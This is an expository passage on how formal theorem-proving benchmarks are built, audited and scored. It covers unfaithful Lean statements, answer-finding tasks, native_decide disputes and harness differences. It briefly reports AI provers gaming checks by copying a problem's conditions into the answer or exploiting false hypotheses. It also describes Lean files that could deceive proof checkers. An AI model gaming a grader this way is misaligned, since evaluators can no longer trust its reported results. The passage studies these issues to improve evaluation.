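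The last group consists of questions that begin with "find all" or "determine". A contestant has to find the answer and then prove that it is correct and complete. In miniF2F, Zheng and colleagues wrote the answer into the statement and left only the proof, which they acknowledge is sometimes much easier. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) count nearly 200 of the 244 test problems as requiring an answer in their original form. Myers (2025) notes in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five of that year's problems outside geometry were "determine" problems.

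Putnam problem 2012 A3 is a good example of how much an answer can give away. A continuous function f on the interval from −1 to 1 has f(0) = 1 and satisfies

f(x) = ((2 − x²)/2) · f(x²/(2 − x²))

for every x, along with a condition on its behaviour near 1. The task is to prove that only one such function exists and to find a formula for it. The equation offers little hint of what f looks like.

The answer is f(x) = √(1 − x²), and most of the proof follows from it:

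1. Substituting √(1 − x²) into the equation confirms that it is a solution.
2. To rule out any other solution, let g(x) be f(x) divided by √(1 − x²), for x strictly between −1 and 1. The equation then becomes g(x) = g(x²/(2 − x²)).
3. Replacing x by x²/(2 − x²) again and again brings it ever closer to 0 without changing the value of g. Since g is continuous, g(x) = g(0) = 1.
4. At x = 1 the original equation reads f(1) = ½f(1), so f(1) = 0, and f(−1) = 0 follows in the same way.

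The key idea, dividing by √(1 − x²), comes directly from the answer. Other answers are much less useful as hints. In Putnam problem 2020 A3, for instance, the task is to determine whether a series converges, and a prover without the answer could try both possibilities.

### Separating the answer from the theorem

PutnamBench puts the answer in a definition outside the theorem. The file for 2012 A3 first defines `putnam_2012_a3_solution`, and the theorem then refers to the function by that name. Tsoukalas and colleagues can therefore offer two tasks. In the easier one, the definition contains the correct answer and the prover only has to supply the proof, as in miniF2F. In the harder one, the definition is blank and the prover has to supply both the answer and the proof.

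PutnamBench estimates that roughly 60 per cent of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. Liu and colleagues count 340 problems with a separate answer among the 660 then in the Lean set, or just over half.

The harder task is difficult to mark, because Lean checks only that the answer has the right type. If a problem asks for all functions with a certain property, a prover could define the answer as "the set of all functions with this property" and would then have to prove only that the set equals itself. Lean users raised the issue as soon as Tsoukalas and colleagues released the benchmark. Adam Topaz gave the example of a question about whether the unproved Riemann hypothesis is true. A prover could answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and immediately prove that the two are equivalent. Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, replied that the answer must literally be "true" or "false",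 which a program could check.

That rule works for yes-or-no questions, but Tsoukalas said that the team had no general definition of an acceptable answer. One solution comes from *Compfiles*, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean, whose checker prints the submitted answer for a person to judge. For problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, it prints the function 1/x. This is sensible, although it brings back a small part of the human judging that the IMO Grand Challenge was supposed to eliminate.

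Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their own tests with the correct answers filled in. Liu and colleagues describe their result as the first public one on the harder task, in which the system must also find the answer. In their system, a general language model finds an answer in English and writes it into the Lean statement, and a specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, then tries to prove the theorem.

| What Goedel-Prover-V2 received | PutnamBench (660) | miniF2F test set (244) |
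|---|---|---|
| Statement with the correct answer | 43 | 215 |
| Statement with the other model's answer | 36 | 201 |
| Statement with the answer left blank | 23 | 57 |

The two-part system did only slightly worse when the answers were withheld. The general model found the correct answer to 293 of the 340 PutnamBench problems, so the proofs were the main obstacle. The prover did much worse when it had to find the answers itself, especially on miniF2F. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on statements with two blanks, and they had to remove proofs in which the prover cheated by copying the problem's conditions into the answer. The effect of supplying an answer thus depends heavily on the system, so scores with and without supplied answers are not interchangeable.

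### Why algebra is common and geometry is rare

Zheng and colleagues wanted miniF2F to be usable across proof assistants, so they chose problems that most proof assistants could express. This favoured algebra, number theory and inequalities over geometry and combinatorics, for which most libraries had little material. At least 156 of the 244 problems in each half of the benchmark are algebra or number theory, even without counting those from the AMC, AIME and IMO. Zheng and colleagues warned that this imbalance could skew the direction of research on provers.

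PutnamBench is broader than miniF2F, mainly because it includes analysis. Among the first 640 problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues count 253 in algebra, 226 in analysis, 107 in number theory, 68 in geometry, 26 in combinatorics and 9 in probability, with some problems in more than one category. The team could formalize few geometry or probability problems because the libraries had limited support for them. The low count for combinatorics may partly reflect the mix of problems in the competition, but this is hard to tell without a list of the omitted problems.

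PutnamBench started with Lean, and all 640 of its problems have a Lean version. Gaps in Lean's library therefore also limited which problems could appear in Isabelle and Coq. Coq's large geometry library could help with the geometry problems already in the set, but problems that Lean had no good way to state were left out.

A problem that can be stated in Lean may still need theory that Mathlib lacks. On the day of the release, Eric Wieser, a Lean user, found that the first problem he opened depended on the area of a triangle, for which Mathlib had no formula. The statement could define the area in general terms, but a prover would have had to work out the formula first. Failure on such a problem is weak evidence about whether a model can do the geometry. These gaps can close as Mathlib grows. Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*, lists the geometry definitions that Mathlib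 would need for all past IMO problems to be stated cleanly.

Other benchmarks fill some of the gaps. ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, all of which ask for proofs, so their formal statements don't have to supply an answer. FormalMATH uses a model to translate ordinary mathematical text into formal statements, a process called autoformalization, so people don't have to write every statement by hand. CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems, from middle-school to university level.

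CombiBench also gives some idea of how much the choice of subject matters. With the answers supplied and 32 attempts at each problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 88 per cent of the miniF2F test set but only 10 per cent of CombiBench. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so combinatorics can't explain the whole gap. Still, some CombiBench problems are at middle-school level, and a high miniF2F score is poor evidence that a prover can handle them.

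## When the formal statement is not the problem that was meant

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original problem. The kernel can't check this, so a prover may give a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or fail because the formal statement is false. Researchers have found many unfaithful statements in the best-known benchmarks, and correcting them changes the scores.

### How Lean's arithmetic differs from a contestant's

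Lean requires every function to return a value for every input of the right type. The subtraction 2 − 3 has no answer among the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so Lean sets it to 0. The equation n − 5 + 5 = n is true for every integer, but it fails in Lean for the natural number n = 3, because 3 − 5 is 0 and 0 + 5 is 5. A faithful translation has to make n an integer or require n to be at least 5.

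Lean fills other gaps in a similar way. Dividing one natural number by another drops the remainder, so 1/4 is 0. For real numbers, Mathlib sets x/0 to 0 and the square root of any negative number to 0. A translator who forgets these conventions can write a formal statement that differs from the original problem, although the conventions don't make Lean inconsistent.

In one example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a quantity P equals t² − 12t + 180 on day t, where t runs from 1 to 6, and the solver has to find the day when P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version makes t a natural number, and natural-number subtraction in Lean stops at 0, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and P is 180. The formal theorem, which states that P = 160 exactly when t = 2, is therefore false.

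The same kind of slip can make a theorem far too easy. A miniF2F problem gives (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x+2). One Lean version writes the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean treats 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which gives 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5, which is false, and anything can be proved from a false hypothesis. In *ProverBench*, a forum discussion started by Rute (2025), Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "proved" the theorem this way. Kimina-Prover didn't find the contradiction and earned no credit.

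Exponents can also cause subtler errors. Another miniF2F problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 if ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. On paper, r has to be positive. But Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers through the complex numbers, so when r is negative, r^(1/3) is half the cube root of −r, which is positive. Some negative numbers therefore satisfy the hypothesis but make r³ + 1/r³ negative, so the formal statement is false. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) gives a formal counterexample.

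### Missing conditions, missing parts and contradictions

Other errors could occur in any proof assistant. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is one whose order is the highest power of p that divides the order of the group. The Lean version omits the requirement that p is prime, so a prover can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup has only one element, and skip the group theory.

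A missing condition can also make a theorem false. One CombiBench problem is to prove that the segments joining 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct, so they could all coincide, which would leave only one midpoint.

Some omissions are harmless, and it can be hard to tell which. Exercise 3.8 from Axler's linear algebra textbook, also in ProofNet, concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. The task is to find a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the theorem needs this condition.

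The Lean theorem is more general than the exercise, but it is still true. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, implies that every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. Let U be a complement of the null space of T. Any vector v is then a sum u + k, with u in U and Tk = 0, so Tv = Tu.

Translators sometimes drop part of a problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds, but the miniF2F version includes only the inequality. Problem 6 of the 1981 IMO is to find f(4, 1981), where three rules define the function f. The miniF2F theorem is a formula linking f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y), which is only a step towards the answer.

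Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot. A FormalMATH problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version omits "positive". In Mathlib, 0 has an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1, which makes a hard number theory problem trivial. An early CombiBench statement had a similar fault. To make N the smallest period of a repeating word, the translator required that no smaller number be a period, but under Lean's definition 0 is always a period.

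Lean can hide a mistake because, by default, it may treat an undeclared name as a new variable. One problem in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released in 2025, is to prove that 4kxy − 1 never divides x^m + y^n for positive integers. The translator named this sum z inside a hypothesis and then used z outside it, where the name had no meaning. Lean treated the outer z as a new variable, and the theorem became the false claim that 4kxy − 1 never divides a positive integer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark creators to switch this feature off so that Lean reports an error instead.

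Sometimes the original problem is wrong. Another ProverBench item starts from x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and sets u = y − 2x. Substitution gives u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The English problem swaps u and x, so even a perfect translation of it would be false.

### The 2026 audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such defects. When a statement contains a division, one program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and warns if it fails. Other programs test small numbers to find a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

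They ran these programs on 10,318 statements from 13 variants of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that Lean could certify, such as counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unsound axioms.

These figures aren't error rates. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements, so a single defect can appear in the total several times. Some warnings are also false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 by hand and found that 13 were false. The programs also cannot detect some defects, such as a translation that omits half of an IMO problem.

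Exactly half of the certified defects, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems. Its files often declare a problem's assumptions as axioms when they should be hypotheses of the theorem. In one file, the problem concerns a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the axiom states this for every linear function T of that type. The zero function is a counterexample, and Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from the axiom in one line in the discussion that Rute started.

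### How defects lower and raise scores

An unprovable statement lowers a score because it counts as a failure for every prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 such statements from four datasets, before and after correcting the statements. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. These were small models, and a stronger prover would probably have gained more. The expected loss from an unprovable statement is the prover's chance of proving the correct version, so the loss grows as provers improve.

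A formal statement that is weaker than the original problem can make a benchmark easier. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements (31.8 per cent) in the Lean 4 version of ProofNet. *ReForm* (2025) describes an entry with two mistakes, in which √11 had become 11 and "degree at most 80" had become "degree less than 80". Poiroux and colleagues released a corrected version, ProofNet#. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested scored lower on it than on the original, which suggests that the uncorrected statements had made ProofNet easier overall.

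Ospanov and colleagues did the same for miniF2F, comparing the English and Lean versions of all 488 problems and correcting more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, but many more had been too easy. One problem is to find the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The old theorem gave the prover four coordinates and the equations they satisfy. The new one describes the two curves as sets of points in the plane, so the prover has to extract the equations itself.

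The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, comes in two forms. In miniF2F-v2s, the English and Lean versions match and both contain the answer. In miniF2F-v2c, IMO and AMC problems keep their original competition wording, and the prover has to find the answer. Its multiple-choice theorems join all the options with "or", so the prover must choose the right one and prove it.

Ospanov and colleagues gave several provers 32 attempts at each problem. The results for two of them on the test half, before correction and after it in miniF2F-v2s, show both effects:

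| Original defect | Problems | Goedel-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 4 |
| Simplified | 40 | 37 → 33 | 29 → 23 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 42 → 36 | 21 → 10 |

On the whole test half, Goedel-V2's score fell from 82.0 per cent on the original to 74.2 on miniF2F-v2s and 72.5 on miniF2F-v2c. The older DeepSeek prover's score fell from 50.0 per cent to 41.0 and 38.1. The gap between the two provers was slightly smaller on the original benchmark, mainly because it contained easy versions of problems that the weaker prover couldn't otherwise solve.

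Some of these corrections are debatable. Problem 4 of the 1990 AIME is an equation with three fractions, and the original Lean version had hypotheses that none of the denominators is zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these hypotheses because they don't appear in the English text. The theorem is still true, but a prover now has to rule out three cases in which a denominator is zero and Lean evaluates the fraction as 0. No contestant would consider these cases, since an equation with fractions already implies that the denominators aren't zero.

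In Rute's discussion, Joseph Myers says he follows the opposite convention in his own IMO translations. If a hypothesis contains a division, he adds the condition that the divisor isn't zero, unless this is obvious. By this rule, the older AIME statement was the faithful one. Part of the fall in scores on miniF2F-v2 may therefore come from extra work with Lean's conventions, with no change in the mathematics.

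### The competing versions of miniF2F

Even before miniF2F-v2, researchers used several versions of miniF2F. OpenAI released the original in Lean 3. Kaiyu Yang maintains a Lean 4 version, which has also changed. The Kimina-Prover team and the company Harmonic each published their own corrections. Harmonic also changed which problems belong to the test set, which discouraged others from using its version, according to Rute. Someone then combined Harmonic's statements with the original split. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify the version used.

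The same name can even refer to different problems. In one group of versions, problem 2 of the 1962 IMO involves the inequality √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, and the upper limit for x is 1 − √31/8. Harmonic's version, which is also a correct theorem, takes the square root of the whole left-hand side, and this changes the limit to 1 − √127/32.

A corrected version isn't always closer to the source. In one problem, a ∗ b is defined as a^b + b^a, and the task is to prove that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. The original formal theorem includes the general definition, but Harmonic's corrected version is only 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

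The 2026 audit also certified eight defects in each of the two forms of miniF2F-v2 and lists three counterexamples in each. But Ospanov and colleagues report having a formal proof of every theorem. A statement with a counterexample can't also have a valid proof, so either the statements changed between the two checks or one of the checks has an error.

### From English text to a proof of the right theorem

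A contestant at an Olympiad receives the problem in ordinary language. Ospanov and colleagues therefore tested complete systems on the same task:

1. An autoformalizer reads the English problem and writes a formal statement in Lean. It has up to 128 attempts.
2. Lean checks that the statement is well formed.
3. A prover tries to prove the statement, with up to 32 attempts.
4. People who know Lean compare the proved theorem with the original problem.

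The best system on the test half combined the Kimina autoformalizer with Goedel-V2-7B. Its score depended heavily on whether it received credit for proving an excessively simplified theorem:

| Version of miniF2F | Credit for every accepted proof | No credit for excessive simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Original (v1) | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| miniF2F-v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| miniF2F-v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

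The models were the same in all three rows, and the system never received the benchmark's own Lean statements, so the rise from 49.2 to 69.7 per cent must come mainly from the changes to the English text.

Translation errors can explain only part of the low score on the original version. People judged 90.6 per cent of the Kimina translations faithful, so wrong translations could account for at most 9.4 of the 28.3 points that the system lost. The rest presumably came from English texts that were simpler than the competition problems and so would earn no credit even if translated perfectly.

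The 69.7 per cent score also overstates how the system would do in a competition, because the miniF2F-v2s texts contain the answers. The 61.5 per cent score on miniF2F-v2c is the better estimate.

### People and programs as judges of a translation

Reading thousands of Lean statements takes time, so many researchers let language models judge translations. The paper on Herald, another autoformalizer, used a common method in which one model translates the Lean statement back into English and another decides whether the result matches the original. Ospanov and colleagues compared an updated version of this judge with human experts on the test half of the original miniF2F.

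| Autoformalizer | Attempts | Judged correct by models | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The automatic judge was too strict with one attempt, especially for Kimina, and far too lenient with 128. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

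Taking the best of many attempts makes sense only if the judge of translations is almost as reliable as the kernel. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3 per cent of bad translations, and a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts any of 128 independent attempts. A translator that is always wrong would then pass with probability 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98 per cent.

Another approach is to compare a new statement with a reference translation inside Lean. BEq+, a program by Poiroux and colleagues, accepts the new statement if automatic tactics can derive it from the reference and the reference from it. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, even if one is about triangles and the other about primes, so the program limits which facts the tactics may use. It accepts only 48.3 per cent of the correct translations in a set labelled by hand. It also depends on a correct reference, and with nearly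 a third of the ProofNet references wrong, a good translation could easily fail.

Human judgements aren't fully reliable either. *SemantEq* (2026) re-examined pairs from the test split of that set and changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent. Part of the disagreement may arise because the original annotators compared each translation with the English problem, while the new review compared it with the reference.

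### Provers as auditors

People and models have found errors in PutnamBench since its release. Tsoukalas and colleagues had checked each other's translations, but Lean users found mistakes within hours of the announcement. Some statements defined a variable by giving it a default value. Lean doesn't treat a default value as a condition, so the theorem had to hold for every possible value. Another statement measured the area of a triangle in three-dimensional space by its volume, which is always zero. Myers commented in the announcement thread that it is hard to trust a formal statement until someone has formalized a solution.

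Provers now help find and correct faulty formal statements. During an early run on PutnamBench, Aleph, the prover built by Logical Intelligence, found counterexamples to 15 formal statements and proposed corrections. By August 2026, when Aleph completed the benchmark, Logical Intelligence reported 28 corrected statements. Aleph could read the English problems as well as the Lean code. The company checked each correction by hand, and all 28 are now in the official dataset. If all 28 original statements were unprovable, no prover could have scored above 644 out of 672, or 95.8 per cent.

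This method works best for false statements, because repeated failure to prove a statement is a reason to look for a counterexample. A statement that is too easy produces no such failures. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the false hypothesis about the fourth root of 11 in its proof, and a person had to read the proof to discover the error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a similar case from outside the benchmarks, in which Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős. Only the trivial proof revealed that the Lean statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant.

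*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) proposes that benchmark creators publish a formal proof of every theorem. It estimates that one person could write all the proofs for miniF2F in several months, whereas the research community took four years to find its errors piecemeal. The main objection is that published proofs could contaminate training data, and PutnamBench asks users to keep proofs private for this reason. Creators could avoid this by writing the proofs but keeping them private. But a proof shows only that a theorem is provable. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses also has a proof, so someone still has to check that the argument resembles a solution to the original problem.

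Models can also look for errors directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, checking each for six types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87 per cent of the known errors, but only 30 per cent of its reports were correct. Such reports are useful for choosing which statements a person should read first, but not for deciding which are wrong.

Newer models have found errors that specialists missed. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalized by hand the main theorems of 50 research papers in Lean and reviewed the results closely. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to search for errors, allowing them to test special cases and look for disproofs. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In seven more cases, the published theorem itself was false because it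 lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues reviewed these findings and made the corrections before releasing the dataset in August 2026. By October, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the theorems, and nobody had found another mistranslation.

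## How acceptance rules, tools and budgets change a score

Two provers' scores on the same faithful statements may not be comparable, because a score also depends on how much of a proof the proof assistant can automate, which proofs the harness accepts, what tools the model has and how long it can keep trying.

### How much the tactics contribute

In 2021, GPT-f scored 24.6 per cent on miniF2F in Lean and 1.3 per cent in Metamath with one attempt per problem. The search budget does not explain the gap, because Zheng and colleagues let the model extend up to 128 proof states and try 16 steps from each in both systems. The proofs it found averaged 2.5 steps in Lean and 20.3 in Metamath. With eight attempts, the scores rose to 29.2 per cent in Lean and 1.6 per cent in Metamath.

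GPT-f's one-line Lean proof that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2 leaves the algebra to the `nlinarith` tactic. On paper, (a − b)² is never negative, so a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and since a² + b² = 2, ab ≤ 1. GPT-f supplied the first fact, along with two that the argument doesn't need, and `nlinarith` expanded the square and found the right combination of inequalities. In Metamath, the model would have had to write out all the algebra.

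Zheng and colleagues also tested a program that used no language model and searched for proofs by trying a fixed list of Lean tactics. It failed on this problem because (a − b)² appears nowhere in the statement and the program had no way to produce it. But it proved 18.0 per cent of the test set, nearly three-quarters as many problems as GPT-f in Lean and almost 14 times as many as GPT-f in Metamath. Much of an early Lean score could therefore come from the tactics alone. A new tactic in a later release of Lean or Mathlib can also raise a score without any change in the model.

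### Which proofs count

At minimum, a harness usually requires that the file compile and that `#print axioms` list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A benchmark theorem that ends in `sorry` enters Lean's environment as if someone had proved it, so a prover can cite the very theorem it is supposed to prove. The axiom check catches this because the resulting proof depends on `sorryAx`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators instead use the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available for citation. They also report that a bug in Lean, since fixed, had let some invalid proofs count as successes.

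An axiom list offers less protection against a file designed to deceive. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, so it could add a theorem that the kernel never checked or change the meaning of the notation in the statement.

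Lean FRO developed a tool called comparator for such cases. It did so in support of AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions whose organisers want a trustworthy way to evaluate language models in Lean. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, describes how it works:

1. The benchmark's creators write the theorem, with `sorry` as its proof, in a trusted file. The prover supplies another file with the same theorem and a real proof.
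2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer, and exports the results.
3. It checks that the two theorems are identical, including every definition that they use.
4. It checks that the proof depends only on permitted axioms.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, optionally, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

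Comparator cannot detect an unfaithful statement or judge whether a supplied answer is acceptable.

Few people used Comparator at first. When Rute (2025) asked Lean users about it in December 2025, in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, nobody who replied had used it for published results. Boris Alexeev, who had worked on Erdős problems with AI, checked proofs by hand or with a script that he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said that the team behind Seed-Prover, a prover from ByteDance, looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and for final results also compared the proved theorem with the original. Such a strict check can make a score too low. The comparison rejected a few valid proofs because a standard line at the top of a file can change how Lean reads the statement, and the team had to inspect those cases by hand.

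Some newer benchmarks rely entirely on comparator. In the one described in Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the proof and both kernels agree.

### The dispute over native_decide

Some proofs need a long calculation, such as checking that a large number is prime. Lean's kernel can do this step by step, but it may be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

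Ammanamanchi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should ban or restrict `native_decide`, since known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) objects that using the tactic means "trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Lean libraries can replace a definition with faster code, and if that code behaves differently from the definition, `native_decide` can prove something false. Independent kernels can't check these proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Mathlib's automatic checks did not enforce a ban in May 2025, when *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025) proposed a warning against the tactic.

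*Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), however, points out that the tactic is useful and that most of its uses in AI-generated proofs are harmless. GasStationManager, a Lean user who also wrote the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, suggested accepting a use of `native_decide` once someone has found another proof of the same goal without it. That would settle the doubts about correctness, but if a benchmark required the second proof, the prover would lose the time that the tactic saves.

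The grader for Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced undergraduate and graduate problems in Lean, at first rejected proofs that used `native_decide`. Vals AI later decided that this was unfair, because its instructions prohibited only new axioms and the tactic did not introduce any. The reversal changed the scores of seven models by one problem each. Each problem is worth one percentage point, which is also the gap between the four systems with 100 per cent and the four with 99 per cent in the table of 29 October 2026.

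Vals AI's reasoning holds only for older versions of Lean. Up to version 4.28, `native_decide` relied on general axioms built into Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that the tactic would instead add a separate axiom for each calculation, a change that Lean's documentation dates to version 4.29. ProofBench uses version 4.25.2. If Vals AI moved it to a current version, the existing instructions would exclude the `native_decide` proofs that the benchmark now accepts.

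### Forty turns and one submission

ProofBench has 100 private test problems. People experienced in Lean selected them from qualifying exams and textbooks and formalized them, and a second person reviewed each statement. The model receives each problem in English and in Lean, but no informal proof. It has up to 40 turns, in which it can search Mathlib, run Lean code and submit a proof once.

A single submission can follow many attempts, because a model can compile drafts, read the error messages and submit only a proof that Lean has accepted. By contrast, each of GPT-4o's ten attempts at the Putnam problem from 1988 was a complete proof that it could not revise.

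Some models score low on ProofBench because they rarely submit anything. The harness displays a turn counter, gives increasingly urgent warnings during the last ten turns, and leaves submission as the only tool on the final turn. Even so, many models run out of turns. According to Vals AI, nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submitted was valid, but it scored 16 per cent, so it can't have submitted many more than 16 proofs. Inkling also seldom submitted and scored zero. Vals AI concludes that differences near the bottom of the table mostly reflect whether models finish and submit, and much less their ability in formal mathematics.

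This is a fair warning, but failing to submit is also a real weakness, because a user who needs a proof gets nothing from a model that searches until its turns run out. It would be useful to know how often these models had already compiled a complete proof without submitting it. *h1* (2026), a paper on a simple Lean harness, counts a problem as solved if there is a verified proof within the budget. Under that kind of rule, a forgotten submission might not lower the score.

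Early findings about how tool use relates to scores have not held up with newer models. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that models that ran more Lean code tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest. Vals AI finds that for newer models, the balance between searching and running code hardly predicts the score. The strongest models it examined made few calls of either kind. They looked up a particular lemma, tested it in Lean and submitted.

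### Different rules for Aristotle and AlephProver

Two entrants on ProofBench, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's AlephProver, are specialized systems that run in their own harnesses, under conditions that differ in several ways from those of the language models.

| | Language models | Aristotle | AlephProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No | Yes | No |
| Separate auxiliary lemmas | No | Yes | Yes |
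| Lean version | 4.25.2 | 4.28 | 4.25.2 |
| Full runs | One | One | Two |
| Limit per problem | 40 turns | None given | $75 and 90 minutes, then $500 and 24 hours |

Vals AI could not turn off Aristotle's web search, which the system used on 60 of the 100 problems. Aristotle solved 46 of those 60 and all 40 of the others, for an overall score of 86 per cent. It may have searched mainly when it was stuck, so the lower success rate on those problems doesn't mean that searching was harmful. We also can't tell how many of the 46 proofs depended on something it found online. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ProofBench results, records Aristotle's score but leaves it off the chart and notes that the system runs in its own harness.

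The rule on auxiliary lemmas matters most when Mathlib lacks the necessary theory. One problem, from Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook, is to prove that if a hypersurface does not contain an affine variety, every irreducible component of their intersection has dimension exactly one less than the variety. For example, when one surface cuts another in three-dimensional space, the components are curves. Aristotle first wrote about 450 lines of supporting dimension theory, which it could do because it returns a whole file. A language model submits only the body of the main proof, so it has to put any intermediate results inside that proof.

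Vals AI's notes still describe the Hartshorne problem as unproved by any language model. That description is out of date, because Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all have perfect scores in the October table. They must have proved it without separate lemmas, so the ban on such lemmas may have made the problem harder but did not prevent a proof.

The Hartshorne problem also decided AlephProver's score. In the first run, which had limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, it used the full $75 on this problem and returned an incomplete proof, so it scored 99 out of 100. Logical Intelligence then told Vals AI that it had intended higher limits, and Vals AI repeated the test with limits of $500 and 24 hours. AlephProver solved all 100 problems, and its proof of the Hartshorne problem cost $113 and took 69 minutes.

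The improvement came from the extra money. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AlephProver had also failed in three extra attempts at the original limits. It did not need the additional time either, since the 69 minutes it took were within the first limit. Still, AlephProver received a second run after its owner knew the first result, while the four language models that scored 99 per cent had one run each.

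### What a harness adds to the same model

A benchmark that runs many models in the same harness can't show how much the harness contributes to their scores. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured this on 100 random problems from PutnamBench. They first asked several models for complete proofs, with no tools or feedback. Each model solved about 5 per cent of the problems with 20 attempts.

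Requena and colleagues then put the same models in a simple loop. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model revises it, for up to 50 rounds. The model also keeps notes on its failures and can search Mathlib and the web. The Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models in this loop, although the two families had been almost equal without it. On the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7 per cent in the loop with a larger reasoning budget. In experiments with that model, they found that feedback from Lean produced the largest gain, followed by the notes and then the search tools.

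The gap between the two model families partly reflected how accurately they wrote current Lean. Bad imports, often from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, caused 56 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's, but at most about 1 per cent of either Claude model's. A Gemini model could use up many of its rounds on import errors before it reached the mathematics. A harness that corrected imports automatically might have narrowed the gap considerably.

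Requena and colleagues allowed web searches because they were interested in practical usefulness, and they regard writing valid Lean as the main difficulty. Allowing searches is reasonable when evaluating a tool, but solutions to Putnam problems are easy to find online, so their score of 54.7 per cent is not comparable with that of a prover that had no web access.

### Budgets in attempts, chips and dollars

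The PutnamBench results that Requena and colleagues collected for comparison also have budgets in different units:

| Prover | Score | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0% | 184 attempts |
| Requena and colleagues' agent | 54.7% | One run of up to 50 rounds |
| Hilbert | 55.9% | One run |
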